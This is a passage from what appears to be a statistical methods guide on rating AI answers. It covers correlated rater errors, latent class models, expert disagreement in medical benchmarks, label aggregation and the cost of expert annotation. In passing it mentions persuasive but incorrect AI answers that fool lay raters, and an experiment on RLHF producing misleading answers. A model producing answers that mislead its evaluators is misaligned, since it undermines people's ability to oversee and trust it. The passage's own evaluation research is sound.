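Shared errors also bias the estimated rates. Okkaoglu and colleagues found that the model overestimated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and by almost 40 points in the worst cases. Sensitivity is the share of sick people that a test detects, and it corresponds to the true approval rate. The 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time, and about 5% with 5,000 patients, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

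### Letting raters share errors

Analysts can add a term for shared errors to the model. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, did this for groups of similar tests. For lay raters judging incorrect answers, the equivalent would be

log-odds of approval = lay leniency + β × persuasiveness of the answer.

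The model gives each answer a hidden persuasiveness score, drawn from a normal distribution. Lay raters' errors are independent if β is zero, but the raters tend to be fooled by the same answers if β is large. Keddie and colleagues recommend including such terms even when researchers aren't sure they need them, because including them reduced precision only minimally in simulations.

But someone has to decide which raters may share errors. The table shows the best log-likelihood for each solution in the persuasive example when raters in a tier can be right or wrong together.

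| Who may share errors | Persuasive answers labelled correct | Persuasive answers labelled incorrect (the truth) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −157 | −483 |
| Lay raters only | −157 | −109 |
| Experts only | −109 | −483 |
| Both tiers | −109 | −109 |

The result depends on which raters the analyst assumes can share errors. If only lay raters can, the model gets the persuasive answers right. If only experts can, as the check of fit suggested, the model gets them wrong and fits just as well. If both can, the two solutions fit equally well, because there are effectively only two independent raters left, one per tier, and the model needs three.

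Reporting a tie is more honest than confidently reporting a wrong answer, but it doesn't show which verdict is right. That requires evidence beyond the verdicts, such as the raters' reasons. If two experts separately explain a rejection and identify the same sentence as false, they are unlikely to both be wrong by coincidence, although they could have learned the same mistake.

Real datasets are rarely this extreme, but they raise the same difficulty. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, cites studies in which models with different forms of dependence all fitted well but gave different error rates. Koukounari and colleagues report that with ten or fewer tests it is usually very hard to tell from the data which form is right. In some of their simulations, several models gave similar estimates that were badly wrong.

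#### What correlated AI judges show

Recent work on correlated raters mostly concerns language models that act as judges. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), these models share training data and model families, so their errors need not follow the classical assumptions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges carried as much information as 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones. The estimate uses Kish's formula for the effective number of raters,

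n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges, the estimate implies a correlation of roughly 0.34 to 0.44.

Lay people may not have the same correlation as language models, but even a moderate correlation would matter. With ρ = 0.4, ten lay raters count as about 2.2 under the formula, and two experts as about 1.4. Reducing their votes accordingly in the earlier calculation with known error rates lowers the chance that the answer is correct from 66% to about 24%. The adjustment is rough because it spreads the dependence evenly over all answers, when it may be concentrated on the persuasive ones.

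*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also reports that established ways of combining votes could not recover what the panel lost through correlation. Newer methods model the correlation directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses a model from physics to describe how strongly the judges' verdicts depend on one another. CARE, which estimates shared influences on the judges without any known labels, reduced errors by up to 25%. However, a method without known labels still has to assume something about which agreement reflects the truth.

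### Equal weight for each tier

Researchers can keep the larger tier from outvoting the smaller one by averaging the share of lay raters and the share of experts who approve an answer. In the persuasive example, the 30 disputed answers each score (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, a tie. Giving each lay verdict a tenth of a vote and each expert verdict half a vote in the Dawid-Skene model also produces a tie, with a log-likelihood of −109 for both solutions.

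Equal weighting treats each tier as a single rater and assumes that both are equally trustworthy. That is a strange assumption for a study that hires experts because they may know better. When the tiers disagree, the result is a tie, so equal weighting is useful mainly for listing the answers that need a check. Giving experts more than half the weight breaks the tie in their favour, but only because the researchers have assumed that experts are more trustworthy.

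### Prior knowledge about the experts

A Bayesian analysis can include a *prior*, a statement of what the analyst believed about the experts' accuracy before seeing the verdicts. Keddie and colleagues, for example, assumed a 95% probability that one test's specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, was above 74%. An analyst could use the same prior for the experts' true approval rate.

In the independence model, no reasonable prior would recover the true solution in the persuasive example. Even if the analyst fixes the experts' true approval rate at 99%, the wrong solution fits much better, at −338 compared with −484. The true solution fits better only if the analyst assumes that each expert wrongly rejects fewer than about one in 1,100 correct answers. The ten lay raters provide so much apparently independent evidence that almost any level of expert error seems more plausible than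 their shared mistake.

The same kind of prior has much more effect once the model lets raters in the same tier share errors. The two solutions then fit the data equally well without the prior, and Keddie and colleagues' 74% prior favours the true one by a factor of about 100. Because the prior now decides the result, it needs supporting evidence, such as the experts' scores on seed questions that include persuasive errors.

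Analysts could also treat the experts as infallible, which makes the calculation trivial and moves every expert error into the other tier's rates. When Keddie and colleagues treated an imperfect reference test as perfect in their simulations, they underestimated the specificity of the other tests by at least 10%. (What to do when experts disagree with one another is the subject of the next section.)

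### Verified labels for a random subset

Researchers can establish the truth for some answers, for instance by running the code or tracing a claim to its source. Medical statisticians call this a *partial gold standard*. Koukounari and colleagues simulated studies of 250 or 1,000 people who took five imperfect tests, with disease status verified for none, 20% or 50% of them. In the hardest setting, with 250 people, a disease rate of 8% and shared errors, the estimated sensitivities were off by −0.4 to +0.2 on average when no one's status was verified. With 20% verified, the bias was up to 0.1. With half verified, the specificity estimates had little bias whichever model the team fitted. Using the wrong model of dependence mattered much less than having no verified cases.

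The persuasive example is harder because ten raters make exactly the same errors. Suppose researchers verify 20 answers at random and find 8 correct, 6 plainly wrong and 6 persuasive but wrong. If they fix these labels in the independence model, the model still labels the other 24 persuasive answers as correct. Even if they verify half of all answers, it mislabels the remaining 15 persuasive ones. The verified errors raise the lay raters' estimated false approval rate to 33%, but the model still assigns a probability near zero to ten independent mistakes on the same answer.

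Verified labels are more useful here outside that model. All six verified answers that lay raters approved and experts rejected are wrong, which suggests that most of the other 24 are too. This comparison doesn't assume that anybody's errors are independent, but it is imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of such answers that are correct extends up to 46%. The lay tier approved 6 of the 12 verified incorrect answers, a false approval rate of 50%.

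Verified labels also help when the model allows for shared errors. With the same 20 labels and dependence allowed in both tiers, the true solution has a log-likelihood of −109 and the wrong one −124, where before they were tied. For language model judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) similarly finds that a small set of known labels is usually better used to adjust the whole panel's verdicts than to choose the most accurate judges and drop the rest.

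All of this depends on how researchers choose which answers to verify. Most methods in the review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues assume that the choice depends only on recorded information, such as the verdicts. If researchers verify the answers that are easiest to check, persuasive errors will probably be underrepresented, since they are often hard to check. Verifying only the answers on which raters disagree, known as *discrepancy analysis*, also gives biased results, because it treats every answer that both tiers approve as correct and so misses errors that fool both tiers. Researchers can verify a larger share of the disputed answers, as long as they also sample the undisputed ones and weight the results accordingly.

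### One answer key or two?

All these models assume one true label per answer, which the tiers see more or less clearly. The tiers may instead be applying different standards, especially to questions of taste. *Cultural consensus theory*, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s to study shared beliefs, offers a test. Its basic model assumes that a group shares one answer key. Each person knows a share of the answers, called their competence, and guesses the rest as if tossing a coin. For yes-or-no questions, this implies

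2 × (share of matching answers) − 1 = first person's competence × second person's competence.

Agreement therefore reveals competence without an external key. If lay raters have a competence of 0.4 and experts 0.9, and both use the same key, this corrected agreement has a clear pattern:

| Pair of raters | One shared key | Persuasive example |
|---|---|---|
| Two lay raters | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| A lay rater and an expert | 0.36 | 0.4 |
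| Two experts | 0.81 | 1.0 |

If a single answer key applies to all raters, lay raters agree more with experts than with one another, because experts guess less. If lay raters and experts each agree more within their own group than with the other group, as in the persuasive example, the basic model with one key can't be right.

The usual test applies factor analysis to the table of agreement between raters. A common rule of thumb is that the group shares one answer key if the first factor's eigenvalue, which measures how much agreement that factor explains, is at least three times the second's. The persuasive example passes easily, with eigenvalues of 10.4 and 1.6, because the ten lay raters dominate the table. It fails with equal numbers from each tier, where the ratio is 2.3. Researchers should therefore run the test on equal numbers of raters from each tier, or compare agreement within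 and between tiers directly.

Published results can sometimes rule out a single key for both groups too. In the fiction study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts chose the prompted AI text about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. If general readers had used the experts' key and guessed more often, their figure should have been between 27% and 50%. General readers seem to have wanted something different in the text than experts did, so estimating one hidden true quality from both groups' votes would make little sense.

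A failed test doesn't prove that there are two keys, because a difference in severity can look similar. If severity were the only difference, all the disagreements would go in one direction, as they do in the persuasive example. But if each tier approves some answers that the other rejects, and new raters from both tiers repeat the pattern, two keys are the more likely explanation.

The test can't show which key is correct either, since a group can share a false belief. For a factual question, two keys mean that at least one tier is systematically wrong on the disputed answers, and researchers have to check some of those answers to find out which tier or tiers are wrong. For a question of taste, there may be no correct answer to check against, and the study can report each tier's preferences separately.

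## What if the experts disagree with one another?

Researchers often take reference labels from experts, and the labels can depend on which expert they ask. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had two oncologists independently sort 50 treatment recommendations for lung cancer into four categories: supported, partially supported, unsupported, or impossible to judge from the information given. The oncologists agreed on 34. One matched the benchmark's labels on all 50, so the other matched only 34. Many of the cases were deliberately difficult, but researchers who use a single expert to label their items can't tell whether a second expert would have given the same labels.

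### How much do physicians disagree?

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians from HealthBench, an OpenAI test of health conversations. Each physician read a conversation and a model's answer, then decided whether the answer met a written criterion. The judgements covered 34 criteria and 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

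A mixed model divided the variance of the yes-or-no verdicts into three parts:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion variance means that answers met some criteria far more often than others.

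Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as noise in how physicians judge particular cases. But their model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes real differences in quality. Even if every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't, the difference counts as residual variance.

The disagreement rate can be used to split the residual variance roughly into disagreement between physicians and differences between cases. Two physicians' chance of disagreeing on a case is twice the variance of the verdicts within that case. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, so the variance within cases averages about 0.11. General severity accounts for 0.004 of this, and disagreement for the remaining 0.106 or so. The other 0.042 of the residual variance, or 28%, reflects differences between cases.

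No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement is plain inconsistency.

Having only two graders for 94.1% of the cases limits the analysis further. Suppose 90% of all physicians would pass one answer and 50% would pass another. Two graders will split 18% of the time on the first answer and 50% on the second. So a split doesn't show whether opinion is evenly divided or one grader held an unusual view, and half of the evenly divided cases will look unanimous.

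#### Missing information

Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Disagreement was 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty, 13.4% for those whose only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, and 28.0% for those with missing context or ambiguous phrasing. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high with missing context or ambiguous phrasing as with no uncertainty (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). For genuine medical ambiguity, the odds ratio was 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25). A separate set of tags for insufficient context alone gave an odds ratio of 1.56.

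Researchers did not randomise which conversations lacked context, and those conversations may also have different criteria. The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding the missing context would probably leave most of the disagreement in place. But it is an easy improvement. If an answer about a drug dose depends on the patient's age, researchers can state the age or tell every rater how to judge an answer when the age is missing.

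Seven of the oncologists' 16 disagreements were of this kind. In each, one oncologist insisted on information that the case left out, while the other accepted the molecular evidence as sufficient.

### What a wrong reference label does to a gap

If each item has one true label and two experts err independently at the same rate, e, they will disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of the items. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who judged whether language models' answers were correct agreed 84.1% of the time on average, which implies an error rate of about 9%. HealthBench's 22% disagreement implies about 13%. The true rates may be higher if experts tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

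Now let a rater judge a share a of the items correctly, with errors unrelated to those in the reference label. On a yes-or-no question, her verdict matches the label if both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e = e + a × (1 − 2e).

If a fraction e of the reference labels is wrong, the measured gap in accuracy between two raters is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.15, a perfect rater would score 85%. A rater who is 90% accurate would score 78% and one who is 60% accurate would score 57%, so a 30-point gap shrinks to 21 points. Detecting the smaller gap takes roughly twice as many items, because the required number grows with 1/(1 − 2e)².

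The approval gap uses no reference label, so it doesn't change.

Errors in the reference can distort false approval rates much more than accuracy when most answers are correct. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct and e is again 0.15. On average, the reference marks 8.5 of the 10 wrong answers as incorrect, but also 13.5 of the 90 correct ones, so most answers labelled "incorrect" are actually correct. The discerning experts from the opening example approve 25% of wrong answers and 85% of correct ones, so their false approval rate would appear to be 62%. The lay raters' rate would appear to rise from 60% to 75%, and the 35-point difference between the tiers would look like about 14 points.

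These calculations assume that raters' errors are independent of errors in the reference labels. When they aren't, wrong reference labels from experts can exaggerate the experts' advantage as well as hide it. For example, if experts with 90% accuracy make mistakes only where the reference is also wrong, they will match it on 95% of items (85% where both are right and 10% where both are wrong). Lay raters with 60% accuracy and independent errors will match it on 57%, so the measured gap will be 38 points instead of 30.

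### How much does a panel help?

A majority of three experts is wrong if at least two of them are. With independent errors, the probability is

3e²(1 − e) + e³,

or about 6% for e = 0.15. The true accuracies in this table are again 90% and 60%.

| Reference label | Error rate | 90% appears as | 60% appears as | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 15% | 78% | 57% | 21 points |
| Majority of three | 6% | 85% | 59% | 26 points |
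| Majority of five | 3% | 88% | 59% | 28 points |

Panels help less if the experts tend to make the same mistakes. If each expert errs on 5% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, and a fifth of the items are hard, the average error rate is still 15%, but the majority vote of three or five experts is now wrong on 12% of the items. A very large panel would get almost every hard item wrong, so its error rate would approach 20%, worse than a single expert's.

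Experts can agree and still be wrong, as a dermatology study found. In Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues' *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, diagnosed skin conditions from close-up images. The team chose 190 difficult images, which a set of neural networks all got wrong, and 80 easy ones, which the networks all got right. Where a majority of the dermatologists agreed on a diagnosis, it matched the dataset's label for 49 of 74 easy images (66%) but only 45 of 152 difficult ones (30%). The majority diagnosis was wrong for all 14 difficult images of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

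Wrong labels probably don't explain this, since laboratory tissue tests had confirmed the labels of nearly all the difficult images whose label source the team could trace. The 30% is much lower than one would expect for ordinary images, because the team chose difficult images that the networks had failed on, and some were blurred. But an approval study may also choose items for their difficulty, and a majority vote could then be wrong much more often than the experts' usual error rate suggests.

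### Experts scored against their own panel

If a study uses its expert tier to set the reference label, each expert's rating helps set the label she is scored against. Suppose three experts rate each item by tossing a coin, and the majority rating becomes the reference label. Each expert will match the label 75% of the time, because she differs from it only when both of the others disagree with her. A lay rater who also tosses a coin will match it 50% of the time. The study would report a 25-point gap in accuracy even though both groups were guessing.

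The bonus is smaller with competent experts but still matters. With three experts who err independently on 15% of items, each matches the panel's majority 87% of the time. An equally good expert from outside the panel would match it 81% of the time.

Leave-one-out scoring compares each expert with the majority of the other experts. A panel of four works well for yes-or-no questions because the remaining three can't tie. The analyst also scores lay raters against each of the four reduced panels and averages the results, so that the reference labels are of the same quality for every tier.

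Borgohain and Mariathas used a similar correction when they related disagreement to answer quality, as measured by the physicians' own verdicts. Quality seemed to explain 8.3% of the variation in disagreement (a pseudo-R², an approximate measure for yes-or-no outcomes), but 3.0% when they used a leave-one-out measure of quality.

A separate reference panel is cleaner if the budget allows. Neither remedy helps with errors that the whole profession shares, because the other experts will make them too.

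### Expert scores when the truth is uncertain

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) model how an expert should score against a majority label. They assume that if a share p of experts choose the majority label, another expert from the same population will choose it with probability p, so her expected accuracy is p. Her chance of matching at least 80 of 100 labels is about 1 in 60,000 if p is 0.6 for every item, and over 99% if p is 0.9.

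They tested this on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Five radiologists set the labels for nine findings on 500 X-rays, and three other radiologists read the same images. The three matched the majority label about 95% of the time when all five agreed, but only 63% when the five split three to two. The model predicts 60% for a three-to-two split.

A lay rater who guessed would score 50% in both groups, so the gap between experts and guessing would be 45 points on unanimous items and 13 on the most contested ones, although nobody's ability has changed. The gap also shrank for AI models. For one finding, medical devices such as tubes, Gemini 3 was 26 points less accurate than the radiologists when the panel was unanimous and 5 points less accurate when it split three to two.

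Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement when experts' overall scores are low. This is good advice for a tier study, but the majority label can still be wrong. An expert who notices something that three of the five missed loses a point for it. Five votes also measure agreement imprecisely. If 80% of radiologists would report a finding, five of them will split three to two in its favour about a fifth of the time.

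Elangovan and colleagues compared an AI system for mammograms with a simulated doctor, because no outside doctor had read the images. They simulated the doctor by picking at random from the same labels that determined the reference, so whenever the two original doctors agreed, the simulated doctor was automatically correct. The simulated doctor's 97% accuracy, 41 points above the AI system's, is therefore not a fair benchmark.

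### What to do with a split panel

Researchers have several ways to turn disagreement into a label. The table shows how each one treats an answer that three of five experts approve.

| Treatment | Label for the answer | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Correct | The question has one answer and experts err independently |
| Discussion or adjudication | Whatever the group or the adjudicator decides | Experts misread something or the rules were unclear |
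| Soft label | 0.6 | The spread of expert opinion is itself of interest |
| Distribution over plausible truths | Correct in 66% of simulated labels | The study needs to show how uncertain labels affect its result |
| Dropping contested items | None | The study concerns only clear-cut facts |

**Majority vote** is simple and makes good use of independent experts, but it gives a three-to-two split the same label as a unanimous verdict. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, objects to this in the classification of bone marrow cells, where specialists often disagree about borderline cells. The majority label doesn't show its users which cells were borderline.

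**Discussion** lets experts correct a mistake that a vote would only override. If one expert points to a missed sentence, the others can check it. But a senior or confident person may persuade the rest without better evidence, so researchers should record everyone's verdict before the discussion starts.

**Adjudication** saves expert time because a third expert reads only the items on which the first two disagree. With error rates of 15%, that is about a quarter of the items, and the final labels are as accurate as a majority vote of three experts. But Elangovan and colleagues point out that the adjudicator's verdict is only one more opinion, and another adjudicator might have decided differently. Like discrepancy analysis, adjudication misses the errors that the first two experts share. In the example with easy and hard items, both experts are wrong on about 6% of items, compared with 2%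 if their errors are independent.

**Soft labels** give each verdict partial credit. A rater who approves the answer in the table gets 0.6 points, and one who rejects it gets 0.4. The label preserves the disagreement, but with only five votes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of experts who would approve runs from about 15% to 95%. People may also mistake the label for the probability that the answer is correct. If the question has one true answer, each expert independently errs 15% of the time, and correct and incorrect answers are equally common, a three-to-two vote for approval makes the answer 85% likely to be correct, even though the label is 0.6.

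**A distribution over plausible truths** carries the uncertainty from expert disagreement through to the result. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for photographs of skin conditions. Several dermatologists had each ranked the conditions they thought possible, out of 419. The team used these rankings to simulate 1,000 sets of plausible probabilities for the conditions in each case, then checked how often a classifier's top three guesses included the most probable condition.

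In one case, the dermatologists were divided mainly between a haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) and melanoma. Under one of the team's two models, a classifier that left melanoma out of its guesses was right in 70% of the simulations, while one that included both conditions was right in all of them. In at least a quarter of the cases, the most probable condition was considerably uncertain, and a classifier's overall accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between simulations. Scoring against a single combined label usually gave a higher accuracy than the simulations did.

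If three of five experts approve an answer, the probability that most experts would approve it is 66%, assuming every approval rate was equally plausible beforehand. An analyst can use such probabilities to randomly draw a label for each answer, calculate the gap in accuracy between the rater tiers, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the gap depends on uncertain labels.

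This method requires a decision about how far to trust the experts. Stutz and colleagues tried a range of values because nobody knows the right one, and their accuracy figures depended heavily on the choice. With unlimited trust, the method gives ordinary accuracy. More experts don't guarantee the truth either if the model of how they judge is wrong. (Models that estimate each rater's error rate from the verdicts alone face the same difficulty.)

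**Dropping contested items** leaves the most accurate labels but the least representative items. If three experts err independently 15% of the time, they are unanimous on 62% of the items and wrong on only about 0.5% of those. In the example with shared errors, they are unanimous on 74% and wrong on 4.5% of those, and hard items shrink from 20% of the set to 7%. A gap measured on the remaining items may be precise, but it doesn't apply to the hard answers, where expertise might matter most. Keeping the contested items and reporting them separately is usually better.

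### Error or legitimate difference?

Whether a split panel needs correcting depends on why the experts disagree. On one view, there is a right answer and disagreement shows that somebody missed it. A tumour, for example, is either malignant or not, whatever pathologists think. The strongest evidence for this view is that experts sometimes disagree with themselves, which differences in professional outlook can't explain. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia, an abnormal but not cancerous change, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

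The opposing view is that competent people can reasonably give different labels. Borgohain and Mariathas trace it to Aroyo and Welty, who in 2015 challenged the assumption that each item has a single true label and attributed disagreement to ambiguous content and vague guidelines as well as to differences between annotators. In 2022, Plank likewise described variation in human labels as a property of the tasks themselves and not merely noise. Gitau argues similarly that two haematologists who disagree about a borderline cell may be using slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down.

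*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports evidence for this second view. Three psychiatrists rated 360 language model replies to mental health questions on eight factors. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where the safety rules are clearer, and least about ADHD. The disagreement was systematic, and in interviews each psychiatrist described a coherent approach that led them to rate the same reply differently from the others. Random mistakes wouldn't produce this pattern, though a sample of three psychiatrists can't show how common such approaches are.

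HealthBench doesn't clearly support either view. If legitimate differences of medical opinion caused most of the disagreement, physicians should have disagreed more about medically ambiguous conversations, but there was no sign that they did. Perhaps the criteria covered whether the answer acknowledged the uncertainty, which physicians can agree on even if they would treat the patient differently. When information is missing, experts may make different assumptions, and each could be right about the patient she has in mind.

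#### What this means for a gap between tiers

Suppose 80% of lay raters approve an answer that three of five experts reject. If the experts are making errors around one truth, the answer is probably wrong and most of the lay raters are mistaken. Adding experts would make the reference label more reliable. Dividing the measured accuracy gap by 1 − 2e, where e is the label's error rate, would correct for the remaining errors, provided they are independent of the raters' own. If the experts legitimately differ, two of the five agree with the lay majority. Lay and expert approval rates still differ by 40 percentage points, but there is no single correct label from which to calculate a lay error rate.

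A study can still measure how far apart the tiers are without choosing a label. For a given item, let L be the share of lay raters who would approve it and E the share of experts. Then

chance that a lay rater and an expert disagree − average chance that two raters from the same tier disagree = (L − E)².

Suppose that two experts disagree on 22% of items, two lay raters on 30%, and a lay rater and an expert on 34%. Disagreement between tiers then exceeds the within-tier average of 26% by 8 percentage points. The square root of 0.08 is 0.28, so the tiers' approval shares typically differ by about 28 percentage points on an item. If the excess were zero, lay raters and experts would disagree no more than people within a tier do. The calculation needs at least two raters per tier for each item. It can detect differences between tiers that cancel out in the overall approval gap.

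Researchers can check whether expert disagreement reflects error or a real division by showing the same experts some of the items again after a few weeks. Experts who change their verdicts at random are making errors. Researchers can also give the experts any missing facts and see whether they then agree. If the experts repeat their verdicts, still disagree once they have all the facts, and give consistent reasons, a single expert label would hide a real division, and the study should compare lay raters with each group of experts separately.

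## How should a small budget of expert time be spent?

A specialist's rating can cost twenty times as much as a lay rater's, so a study that compares the two usually spends most of its money on experts. Researchers have to decide whether those experts should judge many answers once each or a few answers several times, and how far lay ratings can replace expert ones.

### What a judgement costs

Mercor, which hires specialists to write and grade tasks for AI developers, claimed on its website in January 2026 that it paid an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Later that year, the Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS) reported an average of $111, with advertised rates of $110–250 for doctors and $60–150 for lawyers. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* lists rates of up to $250 for a dermatologist and $150 for a poet.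 The average for all AI trainers is about $31 an hour, according to Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, and simple tasks pay $12–25.

Most of these figures come from a company that wants applicants. Dagens PS also describes data workers elsewhere in the industry who earned as little as €3 an hour. Clients pay more than the experts receive. Mercor's annualized gross revenue passed $2 billion in June, and the company pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If both figures cover roughly the same period, clients pay about $1.40 for every dollar that reaches an expert, and an expert who earns $111 an hour costs the client about $150.

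A verdict costs this hourly cost multiplied by the time it takes, which varies a lot between tasks. In the 2024 experiment on RLHF and misleading answers, students took about nine minutes to judge a program, while the readers had at most three minutes per answer. A doctor who looks up references may need longer. At $150 an hour, $40 buys 16 minutes. For a lay verdict, $2 buys about four minutes at $31 an hour or ten minutes at $12.

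Paying experts doesn't guarantee expert judgment. Mint reports that Mercor has caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. An approval study that hired such a contractor would be paying a specialist's rate for another language model's opinion.

### An example with 400 expert judgements

Suppose an expert judgement costs $40 and a lay judgement $2. Then 400 expert judgements cost $16,000 and 1,600 lay judgements cost $3,200, for a total of $19,200. Twelve experts and 40 lay raters share the work equally within each tier. With the variance inputs from the earlier example with four or twelve experts, the same money can buy any of these plans:

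| Answers | Expert verdicts per answer | Lay verdicts per answer | Detectable gap, R = 0.0043 | Detectable gap, R = 0.0225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 16 | 13 points | 18 points |
| 200 | 2 | 8 | 11 points | 17 points |
| 400 | 1 | 4 | 10 points | 16 points |

R is the variance between raters' overall approval rates. All three plans contain the same number of verdicts from the same people, so noise in single verdicts and differences between raters add the same uncertainty to each plan. The plans differ only in the uncertainty that comes from the gap varying between answers, which shrinks as the number of answers grows.

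The plan with 400 answers can't measure how often experts disagree, because no two experts judge the same answer. The researchers could get a rough estimate by using 360 answers and giving 40 of them to a second expert. This still takes 400 expert verdicts, and the detectable gap stays at about 10 points. If the experts disagreed on 9 of the 40, the 95% confidence interval for their disagreement rate would run from about 12% to 38%. That interval is wide, but it is enough to distinguish experts who rarely disagree from experts who disagree half the time.

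#### When answers or experts are expensive

The table counts only the price of ratings. If someone also has to check each answer for correctness, 400 answers need four times as many checks as 100. Leaving the lay ratings aside, going from k expert verdicts per answer to k + 1 is worthwhile if

cost of an answer / cost of an expert verdict > k(k + 1) × G/S,

where G is the variance of the gap between answers and S is the noise variance of a single verdict. In the example, G/S is 0.1225/0.15 = 0.82. One expert verdict per answer is therefore best until collecting and checking an answer costs about $65. Two are best from there to about $196.

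Each additional expert also costs money to train. If training takes two hours at $111 an hour, hiring 24 experts instead of 12 adds about $2,700, and the budget pays for only 333 expert verdicts instead of 400. With one verdict per answer, the smallest detectable gap stays at about 10 points if experts are much alike, but falls from 16 to 14 points if they differ a lot. Finding the extra experts may be harder than paying them. Mercor's chief executive told an interviewer that AI companies want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply, Dagens PS reports.

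### More answers or more ratings per answer?

In the example, more answers always beat more ratings per answer. Published studies disagree about this, largely because they measure different things.

The best evidence for rating more items, rather than rating each item more times, comes from translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected error markings from professional translators for 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. The test set had 181 documents, and three translators judged every system's version of each. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They counted a pair of studies as stable if every significant difference between systems in one study went in the same direction in the other. For the same number of ratings, studies with one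 rating per translation were consistently more stable than those with two ratings per translation and half as many documents.

Riley and colleagues tested at most two ratings per item in this comparison, and their raters did this kind of work regularly. Less practised raters might be noisy enough to make a second rating more useful. Riley and colleagues also point out that a stable ranking isn't necessarily correct.

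In the same simulations, stability roughly doubled for English–German when one translator judged all the systems' versions of a document, because her severity then affected every system equally. In an approval study, having one rater judge every system's answer to a question conflicts with the rule that nobody should see a question twice. Rotating the systems between groups of raters, as in the split design described earlier, avoids the conflict.

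Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, although unequal ones gave more stable rankings for English–Chinese. Equal shares are safer for a small expert tier. If the two fastest of twelve experts did half of the 400 judgements and the other ten split the rest equally, the group would reduce the rater variance only as much as 6.7 experts with equal shares.

#### Why some measures need many ratings per item

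In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached a different answer for some measures. They simulated two AI models that rate posts for offensiveness or toxicity, using distributions fitted to real human ratings. Model A's ratings followed the same distribution as people's, while model B's were slightly distorted, so a good test should favour A. The team kept the total number of ratings constant and varied how many each item received.

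The best split between items and ratings per item depended on how the models were scored. Mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the human mean, distinguished the models better with fewer items and more ratings on each, as many as 100 in some settings. Counting the items on which model A came closer to the human mean than model B did worked better with more items.

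Estimating absolute errors takes many ratings. Suppose, for example, that ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the people and each model supply the same number of ratings.

| Ratings per item from each source | Apparent error of a perfect model | Apparent error of a model that is off by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

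With five ratings per item, even a perfect model appears to be wrong by 0.10, because two averages of five noisy ratings rarely match. This noise almost hides the second model's real error, since that model appears to be wrong by 0.11. Adding items makes the estimates of 0.10 and 0.11 more precise but doesn't bring them closer to the models' real errors.

The approval gap doesn't have this problem. It keeps the sign of each difference between lay and expert verdicts, so the noise in single verdicts averages out across answers. In this respect it is more like the translation scores, and the budget is better spent on more answers than on more verdicts per answer. But a study that measures how far apart the tiers are on a typical answer, in either direction, uses something like an absolute error. It needs several verdicts from each tier on each answer, or a formula that subtracts the disagreement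 within tiers.

#### Following raters from item to item

Homan and colleagues treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In most studies each rater judges many items, so a strict rater affects every item they judge. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled three datasets that record who gave each rating, and compared two models as before. In one dataset, each group of raters had judged a batch of 20 social media comments for toxicity. When the analysis ignored who had rated what within a batch, 500 ratings were enough to separate the two models by accuracy. When it kept each batch's raters together, it took 2,500. For mean absolute error, the requirement rose from 500 to 1,000.

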